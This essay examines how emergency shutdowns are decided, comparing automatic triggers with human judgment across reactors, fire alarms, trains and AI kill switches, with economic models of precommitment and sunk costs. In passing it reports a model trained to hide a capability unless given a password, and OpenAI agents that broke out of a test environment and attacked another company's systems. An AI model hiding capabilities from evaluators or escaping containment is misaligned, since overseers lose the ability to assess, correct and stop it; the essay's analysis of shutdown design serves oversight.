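# Automatic Triggers or Human Judgment: How to Decide an Emergency Shutdown

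## Automatic triggers, judgment calls and what lies between them

An emergency stop quickly halts a machine, process or activity that could cause serious harm if it continued. Escalators, chemical plants, railways, nuclear reactors and stock exchanges all have one. Some stops follow a rule fixed in advance, called an automatic trigger. When an instrument's reading crosses a set value, called the threshold, the halt begins without anyone having to decide. Other stops depend on discretion, the power of a person or body to decide case by case whether to halt. Many designs combine the two, and how to combine them is an old problem in engineering, finance and public health.

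The problem now also arises in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies run AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, and lawmakers in several countries have required or proposed some means of shutting AI systems down, popularly called a "kill switch". In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects to the name because a switch is only a piece of equipment, while a working stop also depends on law and institutions. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what it can physically halt, and with what side effects; who may order it; what evidence justifies it; and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Designers and regulators settle these questions for an automatic trigger before anyone starts the machine. If the decision is left to discretion, people may still be arguing about the evidence and who is in charge during the emergency.

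### The parts of a stop

Any emergency stop needs a signal that something is wrong, a decision to halt, a device that carries out the decision, and a way of starting again. In a chemical plant, separate pieces of equipment handle the first three. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an engineering text, lists them as sensors, logic solvers and final elements. A sensor measures, for example, the pressure in a vessel. The logic solver, a dedicated controller, makes the decision by comparing the reading with a threshold. The final element, often a valve, cuts off the flow. On a factory machine with a red button, a worker supplies both the signal and the decision. In ISO (1996), an early edition of the international standard on emergency stops, the sequence begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary.

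An emergency shutdown also needs a restart rule, which states the conditions for resuming work and who has the authority to approve it. The later edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, requires that the stop hold until someone deliberately resets it, and that the reset not restart the machine. Because resetting and restarting are separate steps, there is time between them to check that the hazard has gone.

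Each part of an emergency shutdown can fail while the others work. A sensor can give a false reading, a supervisor can hesitate, a valve can stick, and an operator can restart too soon. The choice between a rule and human judgment mainly affects the decision, and a faster decision doesn't help if the sensor is broken.

### From rule to judgment

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, sets out ten levels of automation, ranging from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. Systems in between may only suggest actions, wait for approval, allow a limited time for a veto, or act and then inform the user. For emergency stops, four designs cover most of this range.

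A household ground-fault circuit interrupter is fully automatic. It constantly compares the current flowing out through a circuit with the current returning, according to *Older Home Apartments Plug In Device Protects Against Electrocution*, a notice from CPSC, the US product safety regulator. If the two differ even slightly, some of the electricity may be passing through a person, so the device cuts the power in a fraction of a second, faster than anyone could decide to do it. Reactor protection systems and stock exchange trading halts also act on preset thresholds.

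Some buildings use an automatic fire alarm that staff can cancel. US fire codes generally call for a detected fire to set off the alarm within seconds, but NFPA Journal (2022) notes that they also allow a "positive alarm sequence" if the building has a detailed response plan and official approval. In this sequence, the detector first alerts trained staff, who have a short, fixed time to investigate and cancel. If they do nothing, the general alarm sounds. Cancelling is one kind of override, a human action that cancels, blocks or adds to what a trigger does.

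Perez describes current British train carriages, on which the passenger alarm automatically applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Elsewhere, the alarm only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop at once or continue to the next station, where people can get out more safely.

An escalator has a red stop button but usually no alarm, so someone nearby must notice the danger, judge that it is serious, and press the button.

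These designs differ most in what happens if nobody acts. The circuit interrupter still cuts the power and the fire alarm still sounds, but the train and the escalator keep moving. Engineers can build in a default stop, which takes effect after a fixed time unless someone shows the alarm to be false. A procedure at the AI company OpenAI comes close to this. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. But a person still has to pause the agent, so it keeps running if no one responds. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe cases.

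How far up the scale to go is disputed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) stress that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them, so a designer who automates a stop also alters the job of whoever supervises it. The FAA standard advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Taken literally, that would rule out automatic triggers in many emergencies. The circuit interrupter suggests a narrower reading, because the danger is lethal but the signal leaves little doubt and a needless cut means only a walk to the socket. The consequences of being wrong and uncertainty about the signal seem to matter more here than the severity of the danger.

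### Two ways to be wrong, and four standards

An emergency stop can go wrong in two ways. A false stop, which engineers call a "spurious trip", happens when there is no emergency. A missed emergency is a real one in which the stop comes too late or not at all. Even the escalator button produces both. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He later died. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Making the button more conspicuous reduces the risk of missed emergencies but increases the risk of false stops. Similarly, a more sensitive threshold catches more real emergencies but also causes more false stops.

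Four standards are useful for comparing designs. The first is speed, the time from the first sign of danger to the completed halt. This includes the time the equipment takes to stop, so a train still needs time to brake however quickly the driver reacts. Where harm spreads in seconds, a design that waits for a person is too slow.

Resistance to hesitation means that the stop still happens when it is expensive or embarrassing for the people responsible. Clear instructions are not always enough. Pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around, yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so in only about 3% of cases. AI companies also have reasons to wait. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with advanced models, lists the harm that stopping could do to users and to the developer's finances and reputation, and the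 risk of falling behind less cautious competitors. An automatic trigger removes the moment of hesitation, although someone may still disable it beforehand.

Another criterion is how often false stops happen and how much disruption they cause. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Frequent false stops can also lead to missed emergencies. According to the FAA standard, users tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off alarms when most of them turn out to be false.

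The last standard is resistance to gaming. Gaming means changing behaviour or measurements so that the trigger does or does not fire, while the danger stays the same. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests that the cars would otherwise have failed. When a threshold is published, people know exactly what they have to stay under. Human judges can look beyond a single number, but others can mislead or pressure them. AI is unusual because the system itself may do the gaming. Perez points to an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the user gave a password. A test that relied on the model's ordinary answers would have missed the capability.

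### When stopping is safe

Stopping a system helps only if it has a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without further harm. A stopped escalator is usually safe. A chemical plant that stops suddenly may not be, because the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and a sudden halt can release them. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power at once and slowing the machine under control first. An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands, which is why the US order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 let aircraft already in the air complete their flights.

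A stationary machine can still be unsafe. In July 2013 a parked oil train stood on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters putting out a small engine fire shut that locomotive down. The air leaked from the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

For AI, the safe state is often unclear. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them in a "safe state" but, as Perez objects, does not define the term. A halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems later execute. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in worse condition than if it had finished.

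A stop also differs from an active intervention, such as steering a vehicle or firing a missile. A stop withdraws power or permission, and if a good safe state exists, a mistaken stop mostly loses time. An intervention adds new force, so whoever intervenes must be right about the direction and target as well as the danger. A mistaken intervention can create an emergency where there was none. The two categories can overlap. ISO excludes functions such as reversing a machine's motion or deflecting its emissions from its emergency-stop standard, but acknowledges that they can form part of an emergency stop. In AI, cutting a server's network connection is a stop. A RAND Corporation scientist described to Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, "hunter/killer" agents that would track down and disrupt a rogue system. Using them would be an intervention, and a false alarm could send them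 after the wrong target.

### Two decisions about halting AI

People use "stopping AI" for two rather different decisions. One is to halt a running system because it is doing harm or seems about to. The people in charge are responding to the system's behaviour and have minutes or hours to act. The other is to halt the training or release of a model because it has become too capable for its safeguards. This decision is usually based on a test result and can take weeks or months. Some safety policies fix a level of ability in advance, called a capability threshold, and require stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches it.

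A company can switch off several parts of a running AI system. Inference, the computing a trained model does to produce its answers, ends when the servers stop running the model. User access ends when the company refuses requests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that was still in committee in September 2026, would have large developers keep the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. It would also have officials consider milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving dependent operations to an earlier version. An agent's actions can also be blocked outside the model. Perez notes that a model can only emit a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the account sends it. Revoking that program's credentials blocks the action whatever the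 model produces.

These measures vary in physical reach. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe interventions that range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a data centre, with wider interventions causing more collateral disruption. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward if the systems are confined to data centres. That condition matters because copies running elsewhere would keep running. Shutting down a data centre can also be difficult even when its location is known. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

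Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through a long computation that often runs on thousands of chips. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so halting a run loses only the work since the last copy, and the company can resume whenever it likes. Making the halt last is harder. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large AI project, calls for both a pause at very short notice and a durable one. Any member of technical staff could request a pause through one designated contact, longer pauses would need more senior approval, and training would resume only after the technical team had given the board an evidence-based argument that it was safe. A training halt can therefore be urgent too, even though deciding whether to continue may take months.

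| What stops | How it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| User access | The company refuses requests | The model itself and the company's own use of it |
| Inference | The servers stop running the model | Copies elsewhere, and effects already set in motion |
| An agent's permissions | Someone revokes its credentials | The model's computing, and any access left open |
| A training run | The chips stop updating the weights | Saved copies and earlier models |
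| A release | The company withholds the model | Use and testing inside the company |

A commitment to delay or withhold a model's development or deployment does not cover halting a model that is already running. Perez found only the first kind of commitment in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Withholding a model from the public also does not put it in a safe state. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems were running in an internal test.

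## Whether to bind the decision in advance: time inconsistency and sunk costs

A company can promise today to halt a dangerous AI system next year, but by then it may have reasons to keep going. Precommitment means acting now to make a later choice harder or impossible to change. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he signals to be released, they tie him tighter. In psychiatry, a patient with a recurring illness can make a "Ulysses contract", consenting while well to treatment they may refuse during the next episode.

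An automatic trigger can serve the same purpose if the people in charge cannot easily disable it. The argument for binding the decision in this way has five premises:

1. Beforehand, halting under the stated conditions looks right.
2. When the halt falls due, incentives or preferences shift against it.
3. The shift is a bad guide to what the decision-maker ought to do.
4. Someone can write a rule that picks out the right conditions and still binds when they arise.
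5. The rule's errors cost less than the hesitation it prevents.

The argument for binding the decision in advance assumes that people's preferences will shift, and that the shift won't be a response to new facts. If preferences stayed the same, a sensible person would halt without a rule. If they shifted because the facts had changed, the rule would block a sensible change of mind.

People can often easily agree on a condition in advance because they don't have to agree on how likely it is. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, uses the term "if-then commitments" for policies built on capability thresholds. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. People who expect such a model soon and people who doubt it will ever exist can both sign, since the doubters expect to do little more than run tests. But someone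 who signed because the condition seemed remote may not consider what they would lose by halting until a model meets it.

### When nobody is being irrational

A plan can be best when a policymaker makes it but no longer best once other people have acted on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that economists once thought discretion was at least as good as any rule, because a competent policymaker with discretion could simply follow a good rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this reasoning overlooks time inconsistency.

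One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people were sure the government would refuse to do this, they wouldn't live there, but they know it will give in, so they build and the government pays for the levees. Everyone does what is best in the situation they face, yet a law against building there would have produced a better result.

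Kydland and Prescott find the same pattern in inflation. They assume that unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here u is unemployment, u* is its natural level, x is inflation, xᵉ is expected inflation, and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. If people expect stable prices, the government is tempted to do that. But people understand the temptation, so from the start they expect inflation high enough that the government no longer gains by exceeding it. Expected and actual inflation are then equal, so the bracket is zero and unemployment is back at u*. A government without the power to choose would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

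Short-sightedness does not cause this result, because the policymaker considers the entire future. The result does not require conflicting interests either, since Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

AI could create the same problem as building on flood plains. Suppose that hospitals use an AI agent to schedule operations and expect its developer never to switch it off while patients depend on it. The hospitals then have little reason to keep staff who could take over. If the agent starts to misbehave, stopping it would hurt patients, and leaving it on may be the lesser evil. If the hospitals had believed beforehand that the developer would stop the agent under certain conditions, they would have kept a fallback.

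A trigger that works through expectations has to be public, since a secret one would not change anyone's preparations. Its weakness is that if the hospitals ignore the warning and drop their fallback anyway, the developer must either break the rule or shut the system down when that has become the worse option. The developer's changed incentives are a good guide to what to do that day, but the harm comes earlier, because others anticipate the change. This makes the rule hard to defend when it falls due, and the hospitals may count on that.

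### Present bias

Sometimes the problem is the decision-maker's present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. Suppose that halting a system does 10 units of harm on the day and prevents 14 units one period later, and that the decision-maker multiplies all future values by 0.6. When they plan ahead, both harms are in the future, so the halt is worth 0.6 × (14 − 10) = +2.4. On the day, the harm from halting counts in full while the prevented harm is still discounted, so the halt is worth −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6. The person who planned to halt now prefers to continue, even though the facts are the same.

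If the danger is not immediate, a halt tomorrow still looks worth +2.4. The person may therefore postpone it, sincerely meaning to act, and then postpone it again the next day.

The size of the harm makes a large difference:

| Harm avoided | Value of the halt, planned ahead | Value on the day | What the person does without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.6 | −7.6 | Continues, as planned |
| 14 | +2.4 | −1.6 | Continues, against the plan |
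| 20 | +6.0 | +2.0 | Halts, as planned |

With these numbers, the plan fails only if the harm is between 10 and about 16.7, which is 10 divided by 0.6. Present bias of this strength matters for moderate dangers and for enormous ones that seem unlikely, but it wouldn't stop anyone from halting an obvious catastrophe. A 1% chance of a harm of 1,400 also gives an expected harm of 14, and many warnings about AI describe a small chance of enormous harm.

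Whether the shift is a bad guide depends on why the earlier view should win. When one person holds both views, a reasonable argument for the earlier one is that the person planning weighs drawbacks and benefits alike, while the same person on the day gives more weight to whichever comes first. The case is less clear when different people hold the earlier and later views. In 1968, Phelps and Pollak, whom Kydland and Prescott cite, studied successive generations with inconsistent preferences. A company's successive managers are in a similar position, and the first manager is not automatically right.

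### Competition

Competition can also lead a company to abandon a halt it had planned, even without present bias. Suppose two companies run similar systems, and each system, if left running, causes a loss of 7 to each company. A company that halts its own system loses 10. If both halt, each loses 10, and if neither does, each loses 14, so both would prefer to halt together. But a company that halts alone loses 17, which is 10 from halting plus 7 from its rival's system, while the rival loses only 7. Each company therefore loses 3 less by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and lose 14.

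Each company judges its own interests correctly, and the shift is a bad guide only for the two together. Binding just one would leave that company 3 worse off than if neither had halted, so the rule has to bind both. Unilateral promises are fragile for this reason, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce. Enforcement would deal with the competitive problem if it covered every serious competitor.

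### Money already spent

People may also resist a halt because of sunk costs, which are the money, time or effort already put into a project that no decision can recover. Under standard economic theory, they should ignore these costs because their decision can affect only future costs and benefits.

In the best-known experiment on this, Staw (1976) had business students play an executive at a fictional company in decline. Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that someone else had chosen. The students then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8% of the new money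 if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well. Psychologists call this tendency to put more money into one's own failing choice "escalation of commitment".

However, the experiment had no right answer. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students lacked the information to work out which division would earn more on new money, and could reasonably defend either. Staw found that people responsible for a failing choice decided differently, but did not show that they decided badly.

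Later researchers have also had trouble repeating the result. Armstrong and colleagues adapted Staw's case to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, students gave a larger share to a division that had done well, and the two differences in Staw's direction could easily have been due to chance. They also cite a direct replication by Singer and Singer, in which 96 people gave the failing project an average of 46%. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed data from another 365 participants, who put more money into whichever division was doing better. It made no difference who had made the first choice. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists one failure and one mixed result.

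Other evidence is more favourable. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined the effect with the standard methods of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The evidence doesn't show that everyone clings to a failing project, but a company deciding whether to halt its own system usually faces the same combination of loss and responsibility as Martens and Orzen's subjects.

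Arkes and Blumer studied past spending more directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked students to imagine running a company that was 90% of the way through a project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just begun selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. When 60 other students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to start such a plane against the same rival, only 10 said yes.

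The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, about $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second, $1 million has to pay for the whole plane, which would presumably be a poor one. Arkes and Blumer noticed the problem and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But those students had to pay ten times as much to get a finished plane. No version offered the same plane at the same further cost to someone who had not already spent money on it. Some of the 41 may simply have thought that another $1 million was a good price for a $10 million plane.

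Arkes and Blumer asked a second pair of groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Students whose company had already spent the money put it at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those whose company had not yet spent any. If this optimism extends to safety, people who have spent years on a system may be more likely than newcomers to read an ambiguous warning as harmless.

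Two experiments with real choices avoid the plane's pricing problem. Arkes and Blumer randomly gave some buyers of a theatre season ticket a discount. Over the first five plays, those who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant difference in the second half of the season. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attribute about a third of the effect to a general tendency to overvalue what one owns. This is good evidence that some people make the mistake, although most took the better lottery.

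### A training run that is almost finished

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is often rational to consider past spending, because it can carry information, giving up can damage a reputation, and money or time already used leaves less for alternatives. *Mnemonomics* develops the point about information, arguing that an investor who has forgotten why a project looked promising can infer from the amount already spent that the original forecast was good. On reputation, the philosopher Doody argues that people reasonably want others to see them as desirable teammates, which sometimes means carrying on. Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, thinks that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias mostly involve organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does.

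Suppose a company has spent $90 million of a $100 million budget on an AI training run. A test on a saved copy of the model then suggests that it could help a novice build a biological weapon, and the company's protections aren't ready. The money already spent is no reason to finish, but the low remaining cost is, because another $10 million buys a model that would cost a newcomer $100 million. A pause keeps most of what the company has paid for, since training can resume from the saved copy. The company does lose time, during which a rival may release something better and make the model worth less. That loss can be large, but a manager who describes it as throwing away $90 million is making the sunk-cost mistake.

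The rational reasons for persisting apply only partly. The amount spent is evidence that the company once expected the model to be valuable, but not that the model is safe. Embarrassing management or disappointing investors does hurt the company, but avoiding that harm does nothing for the people a biological weapon would kill. The company could therefore be rational to finish the run even though doing so imposes a risk on others that they would never accept. So the case for binding the company holds even if the sunk-cost fallacy is rare, because the company bears most of the losses from a halt and only part of the harm from continuing.

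Companies can also sink costs on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to start building plants before opponents found out, reasoning that nobody sensible would stop construction with a million tons of steel and concrete already in the ground. The houses on the flood plain have the same effect. A rule can avoid some of this pressure by taking effect early. A developer who must have protections ready before starting a large training run has less to lose by waiting than one who discovers they are missing when the run is 90% complete.

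Another remedy is for the company to leave the decision to human judgment but give it to someone who did not start the project. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, tested this and a second recommendation in a working organisation and found conditional support. The evidence for making people answer for their decisions is weaker. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to repeat a well-known result on accountability, in which the researchers followed the original study as closely as they could. Letting others see the decision might even make things worse. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, people were more likely to persist when they believed a partner could see their decision.

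### The case for deciding later

The people who write the rule know less than the people who will be there on the day. Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by whether the law gets its detailed content before or after people act. Rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to apply because everyone has to work out what they mean in the case at hand.

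Writing a rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation arises often. Engineers understand overpressure in a tank well and can use the same trigger in thousands of plants. A new kind of AI emergency may happen once or never, and then much of the work of writing a detailed rule for it is wasted. This is a strong argument for discretion where experience is thin. But a court can take months to decide whether a driver was careful, while an operator in an emergency has to decide as the harm grows. The damage done during deliberation is therefore a disadvantage of applying a standard in an emergency.

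Critics often complain that rules cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should. Kaplow separates this problem from the timing of the decision, because rules and standards can both be simple or detailed. A trigger can combine several signals and exceptions and still leave nothing to decide during the emergency, though it will take more work to write and test.

For AI, even the signal is uncertain. The ideal test of whether a model could guide a novice to a weapon would be to give novices the model and see whether they succeed. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model may do badly on these because the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or well because it has memorised similar questions. Some developers leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest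 that the capability is near, and accept that this leads to more false stops.

Waiting can also produce better requirements. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* models a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance costs each company. If the regulator sets its requirement after the companies have made their first moves, it can infer their costs from those moves. But companies that guessed wrong may then have to make expensive adjustments, so waiting is more attractive when adjustments are cheap. For example, adding a monitoring program to an AI agent late may be cheap, but it is expensive for a company to find out that its data centre cannot host the run it was built for.

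The earlier figures show roughly how accurate a trigger must be. Suppose that halting when the trigger fires avoids a harm of either 14 or 4, and that the present-biased person in charge would continue in both cases. Before discounting, a forced halt gains 4 in the serious case and loses 6 in the minor one, so the trigger is worth having only if more than 60% of its firings are serious. If the person would have halted in the serious case anyway, the trigger can only do harm.

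Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, looked for the best compromise between binding a decision in advance and leaving it open. In their model, people know they will be tempted to overspend, but also that they will later learn how much they really need, which nobody else can verify. Complete freedom leads to overspending, and a fixed budget prevents them from responding to real needs. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best arrangement is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave people free to save more.

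Applied to emergency stops, this suggests binding operators only against the temptation to keep a system running. They could halt it earlier than the trigger requires, for any reason they find convincing, but could not run it past the threshold. This arrangement assumes that operators are tempted mainly to continue, and it would force them to halt even when they correctly see that a particular halt is unnecessary.

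### A way out, at a price

An escape clause, a written condition under which people may lawfully suspend a rule, can help avoid unnecessary halts, but a person under temptation will also want to use it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) studies a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the cost. In an extreme situation it would be, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government gets most of the benefit of a strict banker and keeps some flexibility for a crisis.

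A penalty for overriding the trigger can deter the same present-biased person from bad overrides while still allowing good ones. Suppose the penalty is 3 on the day. If the harm is 14, halting is worth −1.6, which is better than losing 3, so the person allows the halt. If the harm is only 4, halting is worth −7.6, so the person accepts the penalty and continues. Any penalty between 1.6 and 7.6 would lead to the right choice in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the trigger's value when planned ahead is −0.6 without an escape clause and +0.3 with one, even if the penalty is counted as a pure loss.

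Suspending the trigger might require a signed public explanation, the approval of a second institution, or a payment. The burden has to fall on whoever benefits from continuing, and it has to grow with the stakes. A fine that would deter a small company won't deter one that would lose billions by halting. If suspension is too easy, people will follow the rule only when doing so is painless, a familiar problem with budget rules that governments have suspended. If it is too hard, people will put up with false stops until they find a way to disable the trigger altogether.

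The person in this example sees the true size of the harm. But if the people deciding at the time can't tell a false alarm from a real one, an escape clause mostly lets them act on optimism, and a strict trigger may be better.

### Binding other people

Most rules for emergency stops bind someone other than the rule-maker, unlike Ulysses, who binds himself. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain, among other things, why societies adopt constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he had second thoughts, because people who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors, and there may be nobody outside a society to hold it to its constitution.

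Both doubts apply to AI. Founders who commit a company to halt are binding its future managers, and lawmakers are binding companies. An established developer that lobbies for a strict rule may be binding mainly its smaller rivals. Binding others can be justified, as it is with speed limits, but not as self-control. Those who write the rule have to justify it by the harm that a halt would spare other people and by their own authority to decide. The people under the rule never agreed to it, so they also have a stronger claim to a hearing and to regular review than Ulysses had against his crew.

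A company that writes its own halting policy can usually rewrite it. Ulysses's crew could hold him to his earlier order because the wax in their ears kept them from hearing the Sirens' song. Directors who own shares in an AI company face much the same temptation as its managers to keep a system running, so a commitment that only they enforce is weaker than one enforced by a regulator or another outside body that loses nothing when the system stops.

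## Dividing the work between machine and operator: reactor shutdown

Unlike a company's own promise, nuclear safety rules are enforced from outside. A plant's owner loses money whenever the reactor stops, but regulators forbid the owner to run it without working safety systems. Engineers call the emergency shutdown of a reactor a scram or a reactor trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which counts scrams, defines one in *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, that either an automatic system or an operator can start. The rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

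### From sensor to falling rod

*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) describes the protection system in reactors built by the US manufacturer Westinghouse. In a typical plant, four sensors measure the pressure of the cooling water, for example, and each feeds its own channel, a separate line of electronics. A channel votes for a scram if the pressure rises past a threshold, called the set point. Two separate logic units, called trains, count the votes, and if at least two of the four channels vote for a scram, each train opens its own circuit breaker. One faulty sensor therefore can't shut the reactor down or prevent a shutdown by itself.

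The two breakers sit one after the other on the line that powers the control rod mechanisms, so opening either one cuts the power. Between 40 and 60 clusters of rods then drop into the core. The system also monitors other quantities, such as neutron levels and coolant flow, and a fault would normally show up in at least three of them.

The rods stay up only while electricity reaches the mechanisms that hold them, so a power cut has the same effect as an order to stop. The breakers use the same principle. Current through an "undervoltage coil" keeps the breaker closed, and the trip signal removes that current. As a result, many electrical faults that might otherwise have prevented a necessary shutdown cause an unnecessary one instead.

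Designing the breaker to open when it loses current doesn't protect against every fault, since a latch in the breaker still has to move. Each breaker therefore has a second device, the shunt coil, which opens the breaker when it receives current.

A scram ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so a reactor reaches a safe state only if its cooling also works.

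### Thirty minutes without people

Regulators decide what to automate by comparing the time available to respond with the time operators need. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains this method to its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Engineers calculate the time available by modelling how a fault develops and how the safety system responds. They estimate the time operators need by breaking the task into steps, or by watching operators do it in practice or in a simulator.

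ONR then adds a large allowance for human difficulty. Safety systems should start automatically for faults that need a response in less than about 30 minutes, and nobody should have to intervene during that time. In simplified form, a plant's safety case can rely on operators only if

max(30, D) + A < L

Here D is the number of minutes operators need to notice the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, A is the time they need to carry it out, and L is the latest the safety system can start and still make the plant safe. ONR counts all three from when the instruments alert the operators.

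Suppose diagnosis takes 12 minutes and the response takes 10. The operators would probably finish in 22 minutes, but the safety case must allow 40. If the deadline is 50 minutes, the task can be left to them. If it is 35 minutes, the plant needs an automatic system, even though the operators would probably finish in time.

ONR calls the 30-minute figure a design principle. It is not based on measurements of how long operators take, which would differ from one fault to the next. It requires designers to provide enough automatic protection, such as a large enough supply of cooling water, for the plant to get through the first minutes without operator action. People are most likely to make mistakes then, because they face stress and many simultaneous alarms before they understand what has happened. International and European guidance for power reactors uses the same figure, though the European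 version counts the 30 minutes from the start of the fault.

ONR allows exceptions for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver already controlling a load can be expected to react to an alarm much faster, since there are few possible faults and the right response is always to stop the crane. Working out what is going on is usually the slow part of an emergency, so an operator with one obvious thing to do may need very little time.

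The principle also covers only the faults that a plant's designers planned for. In a more severe accident, where a fixed rule is least likely to apply, the plant may depend on early action by operators who have met such events only in exercises. ONR tells inspectors to treat with considerable caution any claims about what operators would achieve in such an accident.

The United States considered a time limit of its own but decided against new requirements. For the assessment in the NRC's *Item B-17*, staff assumed in 1982 that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. The staff acknowledged very large uncertainties in these figures. The NRC closed the question in 2000, concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and individual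 plant reviews had dealt with the problem. On the staff's figures, operators still fail about ten times as often as automatic controls in the later period, so the reason to involve them then has to be that they can deal with circumstances the designers left out.

### An override that works in one direction

ONR lets operators act during the first 30 minutes. They may start a safety system before the automatic trigger does, and they may step in if a system fails to work properly. But during that time, the design should give them no way to switch off or weaken a working safety system while a protection signal still requires it. Operators may also shut down early for commercial reasons, provided that this can't interfere with a safety system.

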